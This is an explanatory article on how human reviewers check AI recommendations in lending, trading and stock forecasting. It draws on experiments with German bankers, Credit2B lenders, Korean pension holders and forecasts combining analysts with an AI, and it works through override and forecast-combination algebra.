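# Human expertise for checking AI recommendations in financial markets

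## What checking an AI recommendation involves

Banks, brokers and investment funds use artificial intelligence (AI) to rate borrowers, forecast prices, write research and pick trades. An AI recommendation is an output that proposes a financial decision. Many firms require a financial professional, the reviewer, to accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. They hope the reviewer will catch the model's mistakes without adding too many new ones. How often the reviewer succeeds depends a good deal on the task and on the model's accuracy.

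The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 81% of the financial firms among them had adopted AI to some degree. Of these firms, 54% had at least piloted it for credit risk modelling (estimating how likely borrowers are to default), and 55% named the loss of human oversight as a top risk. It is harder to say how many decisions a person still reviews. In a 2024 British survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited in Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making.

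### The main kinds of recommendation

A loan rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and the lender uses it to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Small consumer loans often have no reviewer. Upstart (2026), an American company whose models rate borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, arranged 558,014 loans in the second quarter of 2026. Excluding one revolving credit product, it classed 91% of its loans as fully automated, meaning that nobody at Upstart had to step in between the first request for a rate and the payout or, for car loans and home equity lines, the approval. The loans averaged about $7,600, and Upstart's fee revenue was roughly $620 per loan, which would pay for little of a banker's time.

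Business loans get more attention from human reviewers, but the reviewers may see the model's score before they look at the borrower themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI tools score companies and draft the loan memo before the request reaches the bankers, and that banks have often adopted these tools without updating their own rules.

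A research note is a written argument about a company or a borrower, usually with a view on whether to invest or lend. S&P Global (2026) describes a client that wanted AI to draft notes on credit questions in minutes while its analysts kept editorial control and final approval. S&P Global sells tools for this work, and its example concerns credit research, not a stockbroker's "buy" or "sell" note.

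A price forecast predicts an asset's future price, or only the direction in which the price will move. Often nobody reads the forecast on its own, because a larger system uses it as an input to some other decision. Valuations of collateral, the property a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying, are used in a similar way. For *Banks are using AI to review loans*, Lugo (2026) interviewed accounting advisers who said that banks let AI update the value of a house or a commercial building. An updated valuation estimates today's price, not next year's, but the bank uses it to forecast how much it will lose on its loans. A loan officer or credit committee still signs off on that forecast. One adviser said this is because a bank has to show auditors and regulators how it reached the figure, and some AI tools produce a number without showing how.

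A portfolio recommendation proposes a mix of assets to hold, and a proposed trade names a single purchase or sale. Robinhood, an American retail broker, offers help with both. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that its customers can now instruct agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can buy $200 of a stock on request, or build an investment strategy and run it overnight. Customers can cap what the agent trades and can choose to require approval before each transaction, which the account holder gives rather than a professional. By late September 2026, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and the agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. That is about 200 per account per day, probably more than most people would want to approve individually.

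### Past data and market regimes

All these systems learn from past data. To build a loan model, developers collect many old loans and record what the lender knew about each borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model rates new applicants by the patterns in the old loans, but new borrowers may not behave as the old ones did.

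This assumption can fail in markets because they pass through regimes, which are periods when returns, volatility (how sharply prices swing) and the links between assets follow roughly stable patterns. After a regime change, patterns learned from earlier data no longer hold.

Suppose that for ten years government bonds have tended to rise when shares fall. In a typical bad month, shares lose 5% and bonds gain 2%. A model trained on those years recommends putting 60% of a fund in shares and 40% in bonds, and estimates that the fund would lose 2.2% in a bad month (60% of 5, less 40% of 2). Then inflation picks up, and investors begin to sell both at once. In the next bad month, shares again lose 5%, but bonds lose 3%, so the fund loses 4.2%. The portfolio's risk has nearly doubled because the relationship between shares and bonds has changed, even though the fall in shares was typical and the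 model's code is the same.

The example is easy to interpret because its numbers are invented. A real fund manager sees one bad month, which could be a regime change or bad luck, and has to work out how probable each explanation is. Lenders face a similar problem. One of the advisers Lugo interviewed listed Covid, interest rate spikes, tariffs and military conflict as shocks that can move too fast for older rating models to track. Banks have responded partly by using AI to bring in newer data, such as recent spending. This data shows sooner that a borrower's income has dropped, but it helps less if the share of such borrowers who default has changed.

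### What the reviewer can do, and how it goes wrong

If an AI system proposes buying $10 million of a company's shares, the reviewer can accept the trade, adjust it (perhaps by setting a lower maximum price), reduce it to $5 million, reject it, or ask for more evidence, such as the data behind the forecast or the results of similar trades. Adjusting, reducing and rejecting are all overrides, meaning decisions to depart from the AI recommendation. Asking for evidence is not yet an override, but it can be costly because the price may move while the reviewer waits.

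Reducing the size of a trade is a compromise that lowers the expected profit along with the possible loss. Suppose the full trade gains $100,000 if the model is right and loses $100,000 if it is wrong, and the model is right 55% of the time. The trade is then worth $10,000 on average. At half the size it is worth $5,000, so the reviewer gives up $5,000 of expected profit to halve the possible loss. That may be sensible if the fund could not easily bear the full loss, or if the reviewer doubts the 55%. Halving every trade out of habit would halve the expected profit from a good model.

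Reviewers can over-rely on AI, accepting recommendations they should have changed, or under-rely on it, changing or ignoring recommendations that were better than their own judgement. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports growing concern about over-reliance among bank leaders, who fear that bored staff will miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time. For example, if a model errs on one file in fifty, an employee who reads twenty files a day will see an error only every two or three days on average, and may get into the habit of clicking "approve".

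A single result can't show whether a reviewer was wrong to accept or override a recommendation, because a well-founded trade can lose money and a bad loan can be repaid. A firm therefore has to judge reviewers over many decisions. It also has to track both errors together, because instructing reviewers to challenge the model more often will lead them to override more good recommendations as well as more bad ones, unless they get better at telling the two apart.

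### When an override improves accuracy

For recommendations with two possible answers, such as "will repay" or "will default", a little algebra shows what reviewers must achieve. Let *d* be the share of all cases in which the reviewer overrides the AI, and let *q* be the share of those overrides in which the reviewer is right. With only two answers, to depart from the AI is to give the opposite answer, so the reviewer is right exactly when the AI was wrong. Overrides therefore turn a share *dq* of all cases from wrong to right, and a share *d*(1 − *q*) from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference:

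*dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than one half. When *q* is exactly one half, the corrections and the new mistakes cancel, so the firm pays for the review without any benefit.

Suppose an AI rates 1,000 loans and gets 800 right. The reviewer overrides 100 of the ratings, so *d* is 0.1. If 60 of the overrides are right, the reviewer has corrected 60 errors and introduced 40, and accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If only 40 are right, accuracy falls to 78%.

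The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a reviewer to be right on more than half of the decisions they reverse. In this example the AI is wrong on 20% of loans. A reviewer who reversed its decisions on 100 files picked at random would be right on about 20 and wrong on 80, lowering accuracy from 80% to 74%. To raise accuracy, the reviewer has to find a group of files in which the AI is wrong more than half the time, which is over two and a half times its usual error rate.

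Accuracy also depends on how often the reviewer overrides the AI when they disagree. A reviewer who always does so replaces the AI's answers with their own, so if they would be right on 70% of loans working alone, the bank gets 70% right instead of the AI's 80%. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on its results, but only by accepting its answer in most disagreements and overriding it when there is a specific reason, for instance that the borrower's largest customer went bankrupt last week and the AI's data do not yet include it.

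The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in lending they are not. If a default costs the bank $5,000 and a good loan earns it $500, a reviewer who overrides an approval saves the bank $5,000 when right and forgoes $500 when wrong. The bank therefore gains from these overrides if more than one in eleven (about 9%) is right. A reviewer who overrides a refusal earns the bank $500 when right and loses it $5,000 when wrong, so more than ten in eleven must be right for the bank to gain. A cautious reviewer can therefore make the bank's decisions less accurate but more profitable, while harming applicants who would have repaid but were refused loans.

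In practice nobody knows *q* in advance, and it takes a long record of overrides to measure it.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Reviewers sometimes override an AI recommendation because of a fact they can point to, and sometimes because of a feeling, as when an experienced banker reads a file and something seems off. Two schools of psychology disagreed about whether such feelings are worth acting on. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuition was impressively good, such as fire commanders who could tell that a building was likely to collapse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out where each of them was right, and were surprised to agree on most points.

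Both accept an account of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory and brings the answer to mind. For this to work, first, the environment must contain cues with a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn these patterns through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The cues need not predict the outcome with certainty. Poker meets the first condition because good play reliably improves the odds, even though any one hand may lose.

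An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein advise ignoring the confidence and examining the environment the expert works in and the expert's history of learning in it.

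Kahneman and Klein describe the future value of individual shares as very nearly a "zero-validity" environment, one where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They rely on a familiar argument from economics that if public information showed a share was going to rise, investors would already have bought it and the price would already be higher. Some people will still succeed for years by chance and conclude that they are skilled, and Kahneman and Klein call finance a rich source of examples. Their claim is about human intuition from public information. They allow that an algorithm may find weak patterns and do somewhat better than chance, mostly because it applies the same rule every time and people do not.

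Kahneman and Klein also consider personal loans a poor place for intuition, and say outright that algorithms should take over. Few borrowers default, so a loan officer has few failures to learn from. The feedback is slow as well. In June 2026, the returns on personal loans Upstart had arranged between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024 were still partly forecasts, and the company expected most of the loans to miss their target returns. Nobody finds out, either, whether the applicants a human loan officer turned down would have repaid, so an officer who is far too strict could go through a whole career without seeing any evidence of it.

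Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found real expertise among accountants and insurance analysts but poor performance among stockbrokers. Auditors appeared in both groups. They may be good with hard data, such as the money customers owe a firm, but much weaker at reading signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for experts to be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Their example from finance matters for anyone who reviews AI research notes. An analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well commercially, but that skill does not extend to judging whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the analyst nor the analyst's employer can easily see where that skill ends.

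A reviewer may be well equipped to question an AI-written note's claims about a company's products but have little basis for questioning its price target. Business lending probably falls somewhere in between, because a banker can come to know an industry well, but the loans take years to succeed or fail. Checking whether the note's debt figure matches the company's accounts requires no intuition and gives an immediate answer.

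Broader research gives reviewers reason to be modest about their own judgement. Kahneman and Klein report an analysis of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. Most of the studies came from psychology and medicine, and they did not test the reviewer's actual job, in which a person sees the rule's answer and may correct it.

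Even so, Kahneman and Klein say that people must keep monitoring an algorithm's performance and its environment, and that an algorithm is suitable only where changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete. They concede that monitoring is difficult because operators become passive when an algorithm is in charge, an effect psychologists call automation bias. Klein puts some faith in experts' ability to notice that a situation is strange and fits no familiar category. A reviewer would need that ability in a regime change, but regime changes are rare and the feedback on them is unclear, so few reviewers get much practice. An experienced trader may well be right that the market has stopped behaving normally and still be no better than the model at predicting prices.

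## Bankers reviewing an AI's loan ratings

Kahneman and Klein would leave personal loans to an algorithm. One of Germany's largest savings banks instead tried having an AI rate the loans and giving a banker the final say. In 2021 the bank was considering letting its customers invest in other people's personal loans and needed a way to advise them on which loans to fund. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used the project to find out whether bankers improve an AI's advice, and whether customers treat the advice differently when a banker is involved.

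### What the bankers changed

The researchers trained a neural network, a type of AI model, on about a million past loans from an online platform where private investors fund other people's loans. The model used each loan's amount, term, interest rate, monthly instalment and purpose, along with the borrower's income and occupation. It correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans that were not in its training data.

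Twenty-seven experienced bankers from two branches took part. The researchers chose 24 loans, balanced between low and high risk and between repaid and defaulted, and showed each banker ten at random. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI. For each loan, they rated the risk on a seven-step scale and recommended whether to invest. They then saw the AI's risk rating and gave a second rating and recommendation. To encourage care, the researchers picked one first-round and one second-round recommendation from each banker and paid €10 for each that was right. Each banker took about ten minutes, or roughly 30 seconds per judgement.

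Seeing the AI's rating moved the bankers part of the way towards it. Their investment recommendations matched the AI's on about 58% of loans beforehand and 70% afterwards, and the average gap between their risk ratings and the AI's shrank from 1.4 steps to 0.9. The bankers' final recommendations were right less often than the AI's by 3 percentage points, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

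Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. The override formula from the previous section allows a rough estimate of how good the bankers' departures from the AI were, a calculation that Yang and colleagues did not make themselves. The bankers differed from the AI on 30% of loans, so *d* is 0.30, and accuracy changed by −0.03:

0.30 × (2*q* − 1) = −0.03, so *q* = 0.45

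The 27 bankers made 270 final recommendations and departed from the AI in about 81 of them. They were right in roughly 36 of these cases and wrong in 45. They needed to be right in at least 41 to improve on the AI.

This estimate is imprecise. Based on the p-value, the true change in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2, which puts *q* between roughly 0.37 and 0.53. The bankers also saw only the AI's risk rating, not its advice on whether to invest, because the researchers wanted them to think about the rating instead of copying an answer. A banker who disagreed with the AI's advice therefore did not knowingly overrule it. They might have agreed that a loan was risky but thought the interest rate made up for it.

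Even so, the bankers seem to have had some skill at finding the AI's mistakes, because random overrides would probably have been right only about 30% of the time. But they overrode the AI too often to benefit from that skill. They disagreed with it on 42% of loans before seeing its rating and still disagreed on 30% afterward, although they had no facts about the borrowers that the AI lacked.

The ten loans that the researchers later showed to customers illustrate this. For each loan, the researchers used the bankers' most common answer. The AI advised against lending €30,000 to an engineer for renovations, but the bankers advised in favour, and the engineer repaid. The AI favoured a €5,000 loan to a care worker at almost 20% interest, but the bankers opposed it, and that borrower also repaid. The bankers had corrected one error and introduced another, so they and the AI were each right on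 seven of the ten loans. Both were wrong about two other loans, including one of €12,000 to another care worker, who defaulted. The bankers had rated that loan two steps riskier than the AI did but still recommended investing.

### How a banker's involvement affects customers

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers in the two branches. Yang and colleagues excluded seven who gave the same answer for every loan, leaving 130. For each of the ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided once before receiving advice and once after. At least a tenth of them would win a draw and be paid the real outcome of one of their decisions.

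The researchers randomly assigned customers to one of three groups. The 45 customers in the first group received the AI's own advice. The 42 in the second received the bankers' advice and learned that a bank manager had worked with an AI and made the final decision. The 43 in the third received the same bankers' advice with no mention of AI.

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% of the time when they knew a banker had worked with the AI. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, a banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The third group followed the advice about as often as the second, so the increase does not seem to come from a belief that two advisers are better than one.

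The effect was strongest on the riskier loans, at 21.3 points. On the safer ones it was 9.4 points, which could be chance. It may be unwise to rely on a banker's judgment for riskier loans. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. Those underwriters were not reviewing an AI's ratings, so the comparison with the German bankers is only suggestive.

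A weakness of the branch experiment is that the groups read different descriptions of their adviser. Customers in the two banker groups read, for instance, that the manager's pay gave no incentive to mislead them. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in 2024, with 87 people in the final analysis. Everyone received identical advice, read adviser descriptions of similar length, and learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. A banker's involvement still raised the rate at which people followed the advice by 7.1 points. This is about half the effect in the branches, though the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

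The online experiment also looked at why people followed the banker. Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed on average that an AI would be right 69% of the time, a banker 65%, and a banker using an AI 76%. But participants with higher expectations were not noticeably more likely to follow the advice, and accounting for expectations barely changed the effect of the banker.

Participants who felt more emotional trust in the adviser did tend to follow the advice more. The researchers measured this trust by asking whether participants felt comfortable and content relying on the adviser. A banker's involvement increased it among people who were unsure of their own choices. Yang and colleagues conclude that customers were responding mainly to reassurance rather than to a belief that the advice was better. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that customers followed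 the banker more. Participants answered the trust questions after deciding, so some may have reported feeling comfortable because they had already followed the advice.

### Why it helped here, and when it would do harm

Because seven of the ten recommendations were right, customers who followed them more closely generally made better decisions. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who knew a banker had worked with the AI had final payoffs about 45% higher than those advised by the AI alone, and that the gain came from the riskier loans.

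The 45% estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to losing a whole €100 stake, so it does not mean that customers ended up with 45% more euros. Across all three groups, the average payoff per loan was €115 on the customers' own first choices and €111 after advice. Given the terms of the ten loans, a customer who followed the bankers' advice exactly would have lost one stake and averaged about €111 per loan. A customer who ignored the advice and invested in every loan would have lost three stakes but still averaged about €112, because the high interest on repaid loans made up for the defaults. The advice was therefore worth more to customers who wanted to avoid losses than to those who only wanted the highest average return.

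A banker's involvement would also persuade customers to follow bad advice. Suppose that in 150 of every 1,000 decisions, it leads customers to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise have done the opposite. If the advice is right in 70% of those 150 cases, customers make 105 right decisions instead of 45, a gain of 60. If a regime change has reduced that to 40%, they make 60 right decisions instead of 90, a loss of 30.

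Yang and colleagues give a similar warning and call for continuous checks on the quality of the advice. Their results make the warning more pressing, because the bankers made the advice more persuasive without making it measurably more accurate. The bankers caught some errors but added about as many. Customers had no way to tell, and a customer who hears that a banker made the final decision might reasonably assume that the review caught some errors.

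### Lenders with information of their own

An earlier experiment found that human discretion improved lending, at least for some borrowers. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that lend to other businesses by selling them goods and letting them pay later. These companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time. The service turned each prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit.

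At the end of November 2018, Credit2B added a slider to the screens of about half of the lenders, chosen at random. The slider started at the AI's recommended limit, and instructions told the lenders to move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Lenders with the slider deviated further from the AI's recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that became overdue fell by 13% more than for the other lenders. Their loans also became less likely to be sent to a debt collector.

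Almost all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which there was little public information. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it on publicly listed companies or on private companies that used social media. Costello and colleagues infer that the AI could already use the public information on these companies, which left less for a human to add.

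The German bankers, however, saw the same seven facts as the AI and never met the borrowers, so they could only weigh the facts differently. A supplier may know more, for example from visiting a customer's premises or hearing that a large order is coming. One lender in the Credit2B data had recorded a customer's message that began, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". Someone who knows the customer may learn something from a message like that, but a model that relies on accounts and payment records would miss it.

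The lenders could also choose where to use their knowledge. Their portfolios averaged more than 7,000 borrowers, and they could change the AI's figure a lot for one borrower and barely at all for another. The bankers had to give a yes-or-no opinion on every loan they saw, so a small doubt either reversed their recommendation or had no effect on it. A lender with the same doubt could lower the credit limit slightly.

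The two experiments also made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared bankers who had seen an AI's rating with the AI alone, while Costello and colleagues compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less. Even before lenders had the slider, the amounts they lent differed from the AI's recommendations by 62% on average. So the results suggest that extra discretion helped these lenders, but they don't show how the AI would have done if nobody could have changed its limits.

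When several lenders were competing for the same borrower, late payments got worse for lenders with the slider relative to those without it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the lenders were knowingly accepting more risk to win sales, and orders rose 68% more for lenders with the slider. If so, they were pursuing a goal that the AI's score did not include. But the order figures cover each lender's whole business, so they cannot show whether the extra sales came from the contested borrowers. The increase is also very large for such a short period.

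Other reasons for caution are that two months is too short to see many loans fail, the researchers did not publish in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The finding about private companies without social media is more believable because it fits a long-standing theory that relationships matter most when public information is scarce. But it dates from 2018, and there may now be fewer borrowers about whom a model can find so little.

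### Can clients catch the errors themselves?

If a banker lets a bad recommendation through, the client might still notice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment with 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55, all of whom had workplace pensions in which they choose the investments and bear the risk. Participants used a table of past returns and risk levels to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio next to their own and could revise their choices. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their final portfolio did in a simulation.

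The researchers had given the same table to two OpenAI models that were leading systems in early 2024, when the experiment took place. They asked each model 100 times and got varying answers. GPT-4 Turbo's most common portfolio, which came up 32 times, was aggressive, with half the money in two high-risk products. GPT-4o's most common portfolio, which came up 16 times, was cautious, with 40% in the two safest. The researchers showed each participant one of these two portfolios, chosen at random.

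Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale from 0, the cautious recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one. After adjusting for where people started, the two groups ended up 0.37 apart on average, which means that about 37% of the difference between the recommendations passed into people's portfolios, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points either way. Those randomly assigned to see the aggressive recommendation ended up with a higher expected return and more risk, but with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk.

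Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolio after seeing the recommendation, and 95% of those moved towards it, on average by about half the distance. Moving only partway limits both the damage from a bad recommendation and the benefit of a good one. Suppose a sound system would recommend that a client put 30% of a pension in shares, and a faulty one would recommend 60%. If 37% of the difference carries through to the client's choice, the fault leads the client to hold about 11 percentage points more in shares, or $11,000 on a pension of $100,000.

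Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. The explanation made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the advice. Pass-through was 32% without it and 41% with it, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but there was no sign that explanations made people more sceptical.

Neither portfolio contained a deliberate mistake, so the experiment cannot show how many people would spot an obvious one. But many people were poor at comparing the AI's portfolio with their own, even with the figures in front of them. About 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, when by the researchers' calculations this was true for only 3%. People who wrongly believed it moved about 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared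 with 26% for everyone else. They resisted the advice without having found a fault in it, because they had misjudged their own portfolio.

A bank should therefore not count on its clients to catch what its bankers miss. The Korean participants moved a good part of the way towards whichever portfolio they saw, even though no banker had vouched for it. The German results suggest that a banker's approval would have moved them further.

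## Human analysts and an AI stock analyst

The lenders who used Credit2B gained from extra discretion mainly when little public information was available about a borrower. Stock analysts, who study companies for brokers and forecast their share prices, offer a larger test of where human knowledge helps. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI to forecast share prices for the same companies as the analysts. They looked for the types of company where the analysts or the AI did better, then combined the forecasts.

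### How the AI analyst worked

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe the method in detail in a January 2022 draft with the same title. The draft covers 820,099 analyst forecasts made between 2001 and 2018, each predicting a company's share price 12 months later. For each one, the AI made its own forecast for the same company and date, using only public information from before that day.

The AI's inputs included the company's past share prices, earnings and accounts, the size of its industry, the competition it faced, and economic figures such as inflation, interest rates and the oil price. The AI also used the tone of companies' filings with the American securities regulator, measured partly by counting positive and negative words. The researchers left out the analysts' forecasts so the AI could not copy them.

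For forecasts made in a given year, the researchers trained the AI on data from the previous three years. If the market had fallen in any of those years, they added earlier years so that the data also covered the period before the fall. Analysts beat the simplest method the researchers tried, which adds up the effects of a few selected inputs, 76% of the time. Three more flexible methods could learn, for example, that debt matters more when interest rates are high, and analysts beat each of these about 47% of the time. The final AI analyst combined these three methods, and analysts beat it 44% of the time.

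This AI predates today's language models. It reduced a company's filings to tone scores and could not analyze the arguments in them. The text contributed only about a tenth of the AI's predictive power.

### How often it beat the analysts

A forecast won if it was closer to the actual price, however small the margin. The AI won 54.5% of the time in the published version of the study, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). The figure was 55.9% in the 2022 draft.

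The AI's lead was modest and varied from year to year. In the draft, the analysts' share of wins ranged from 26% in 2001 to 52% in 2010 and tended to rise over time. The analysts who had been in the more accurate half of their profession in each of the previous five years, about 7% of the total, won 49.9% of the time against the AI.

The result may slightly overstate the AI's performance, because Cao and colleagues kept improving the AI until they were confident that it could beat the analysts. Analysts also have goals besides accuracy. Optimistic forecasts help them stay on good terms with company managers and can please companies that are clients of their employer. In the draft, the median forecast was 8% too high.

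To find out how much this optimism mattered, the researchers trained a model to predict each analyst's bias and subtracted it from the forecast. In the draft, this raised the analysts' share of wins from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing 69% of the gap to 50%. In the published version, according to Maryland Smith Research, the correction raised their share by only one percentage point, to 46.5%, closing about 22% of the gap. The later figure suggests that most of the AI's lead came from using information better, but the large change between versions makes it hard to be sure.

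### Where each side did better

Analysts did relatively better with small companies and with those whose shares trade so rarely that a modest order can move the price. They also did relatively better with companies that have many intangible assets, such as research, software and staff know-how. Two drug companies might spend the same amount on research, but an analyst who knows the field may be able to tell which has the more promising drug.

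Analysts also had better odds of beating the AI when a company had more debt, which the 2022 draft used as a measure of its risk of financial distress. In the first version of the study, from May 2021, Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when the shares of a whole industry had fallen. They suggest that the AI could not learn much from events that were rare in its data. This is some evidence that people are useful in a regime change, but it concerns only their accuracy relative to the AI's. Analysts may have forecast badly in a downturn and still beaten the AI.

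The AI did better when a company had published a lot. The researchers measured this by counting the reports that American companies must file when something important happens, such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive. An analyst who covers a dozen companies may struggle to read all of these, but the AI could process every one.

The draft also covers the largest disagreements between the analysts and the AI. At companies that filed more reports, the AI won more of these disagreements, but the analysts did not win fewer. So a reviewer shouldn't assume the AI is right in a large disagreement just because the company has filed many reports.

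These results are average differences across many forecasts. A reviewer can use them to judge where an override is more likely to be right, but the analyst may still do worse than the AI on a small company with many patents.

### Why combining can beat choosing

Even if an AI is usually more accurate than an analyst, the analyst's forecasts can still be useful. When the two make different mistakes, averaging their forecasts cancels out some of the error. If the AI's forecast for a share is $8 too high and the analyst's is $4 too low, their average is $2 too high.

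Suppose that neither forecaster is biased, so their errors average zero. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of their errors, a measure of how large the errors typically are. Let ρ be the error correlation, which is 1 if the two always err together in the same direction and in proportion, and 0 if their errors have no linear relationship. A combined forecast gives weight *w* to the first forecaster and 1 − *w* to the second. The variance of its error, which is the standard deviation squared, is:

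*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the AI's typical error is $10, the analyst's is $12, and the error correlation is 0.5. The best weight on the AI is (144 − 60) / (100 + 144 − 120), or 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for the analyst. If the AI forecasts a price of $110 and the analyst forecasts $125, the combined forecast is about $115. Its typical error is $9.30, lower than either forecaster's.

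The benefit depends heavily on the error correlation:

| Error correlation | Weight on the AI | Weight on the analyst | Typical error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | $7.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | $8.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | $9.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.16 | $9.90 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 0 | $10.00 |

The weaker forecaster gets a positive weight only if the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is below σ₁/σ₂, where σ₁ is the smaller typical error and σ₂ the larger. Here that ratio is 10/12, or about 0.83. Above that level, the analyst mostly repeats the AI's mistakes and adds some more.

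A reviewer can therefore add value by knowing something different, even when they are less accurate overall. Suppose a fund can pair the same AI with one of two analysts. The first has a typical error of $11 but tends to make the same errors as the AI, with a correlation of 0.8. The second has a typical error of $15 but uses very different information, and the correlation is only 0.1. Combining the AI's estimates with the first analyst's gives a typical error of $9.80 at best, compared with $8.70 for the second. The fund should choose the second analyst, who would do much worse alone. For the same reason, a second AI trained on similar data may add little.

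Combining two forecasts is useful when a reviewer can't tell in advance which will be closer, as is usually the case. A reviewer who can tell should use the closer one. Combining also requires an answer that can be adjusted by degrees, though a banker who must approve or refuse a loan could still average two estimates of the risk before deciding.

A firm has to estimate the weights from past forecasts, and the estimates may be poor if it has few forecasts or the market has changed. A simple average is a reasonable fallback. In the main example, its typical error is $9.50, only slightly larger than the error with the best weights.

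### What the combined forecast achieved

Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs instead of using this formula. They also added facts such as each analyst's experience. The model learned how to use this information, so it could rely on analysts more for some companies than for others.

The combined model was more accurate than the analysts 57.8% of the time, according to the researchers' summary in IR Impact, *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). The asset manager Alpha Architect reports that, in the published version of the paper, the combined model was more accurate than the AI alone 54.8% of the time. In the 2022 draft, it beat the AI alone in 16 of 18 years.

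In the example with typical errors of $10 and $12, if the errors follow a bell curve, the AI would beat the analyst about 57% of the time, and the combined forecast would beat the AI about 56% of the time. Both figures are slightly higher than the study's, so a win rate of about 55% may correspond to a reduction in typical error of only a few percent.

The results were more striking for extreme errors, which the researchers defined as errors larger than 90% of those analysts had made on the same company over the previous three years. In the published version, the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The figures in the 2022 draft were 76% and 32%.

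These percentages don't show the total number of extreme errors, because a model that avoids an analyst's extreme error may make one of its own elsewhere. The draft's figures imply that the analysts made about 108 extreme errors per 1,000 forecasts and the AI about 124. The AI was closer more often, but also slightly more likely to be badly wrong. The combined model would have made about 99 extreme errors, including a few where neither the analyst nor the AI had made one. That is about a fifth fewer than the AI alone, but only about 8% fewer than the analysts. The published model may have done better, but its headline percentages aren't enough to calculate a total.

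The draft also shows why a second opinion is useful. The analyst and the AI both made an extreme error on the same forecast in only about 25 of every 1,000 cases, so in roughly four out of five cases where the AI was badly wrong, the analyst was not. The combined model still failed to correct most of the AI's extreme errors, probably because it usually had no information showing which of the two forecasts was more reliable.

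In this study, software combined the analysts' forecasts with the AI's after the analysts had made them, and no analyst reviewed an AI recommendation. The results show that the analysts knew something the AI did not, but people who see both forecasts may combine them less well than the software did. The German bankers disagreed with their AI too often to benefit from what they knew.

### Do the human advantages persist?

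The forecasts in Cao and colleagues' study end in 2018, and newer research is mixed. *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) compared analysts with machine-learning models at forecasting company earnings less than a year ahead in 47 stock markets. American analysts beat the models about 85% to 90% of the time, far more often than they beat Cao and colleagues' AI at forecasting share prices.

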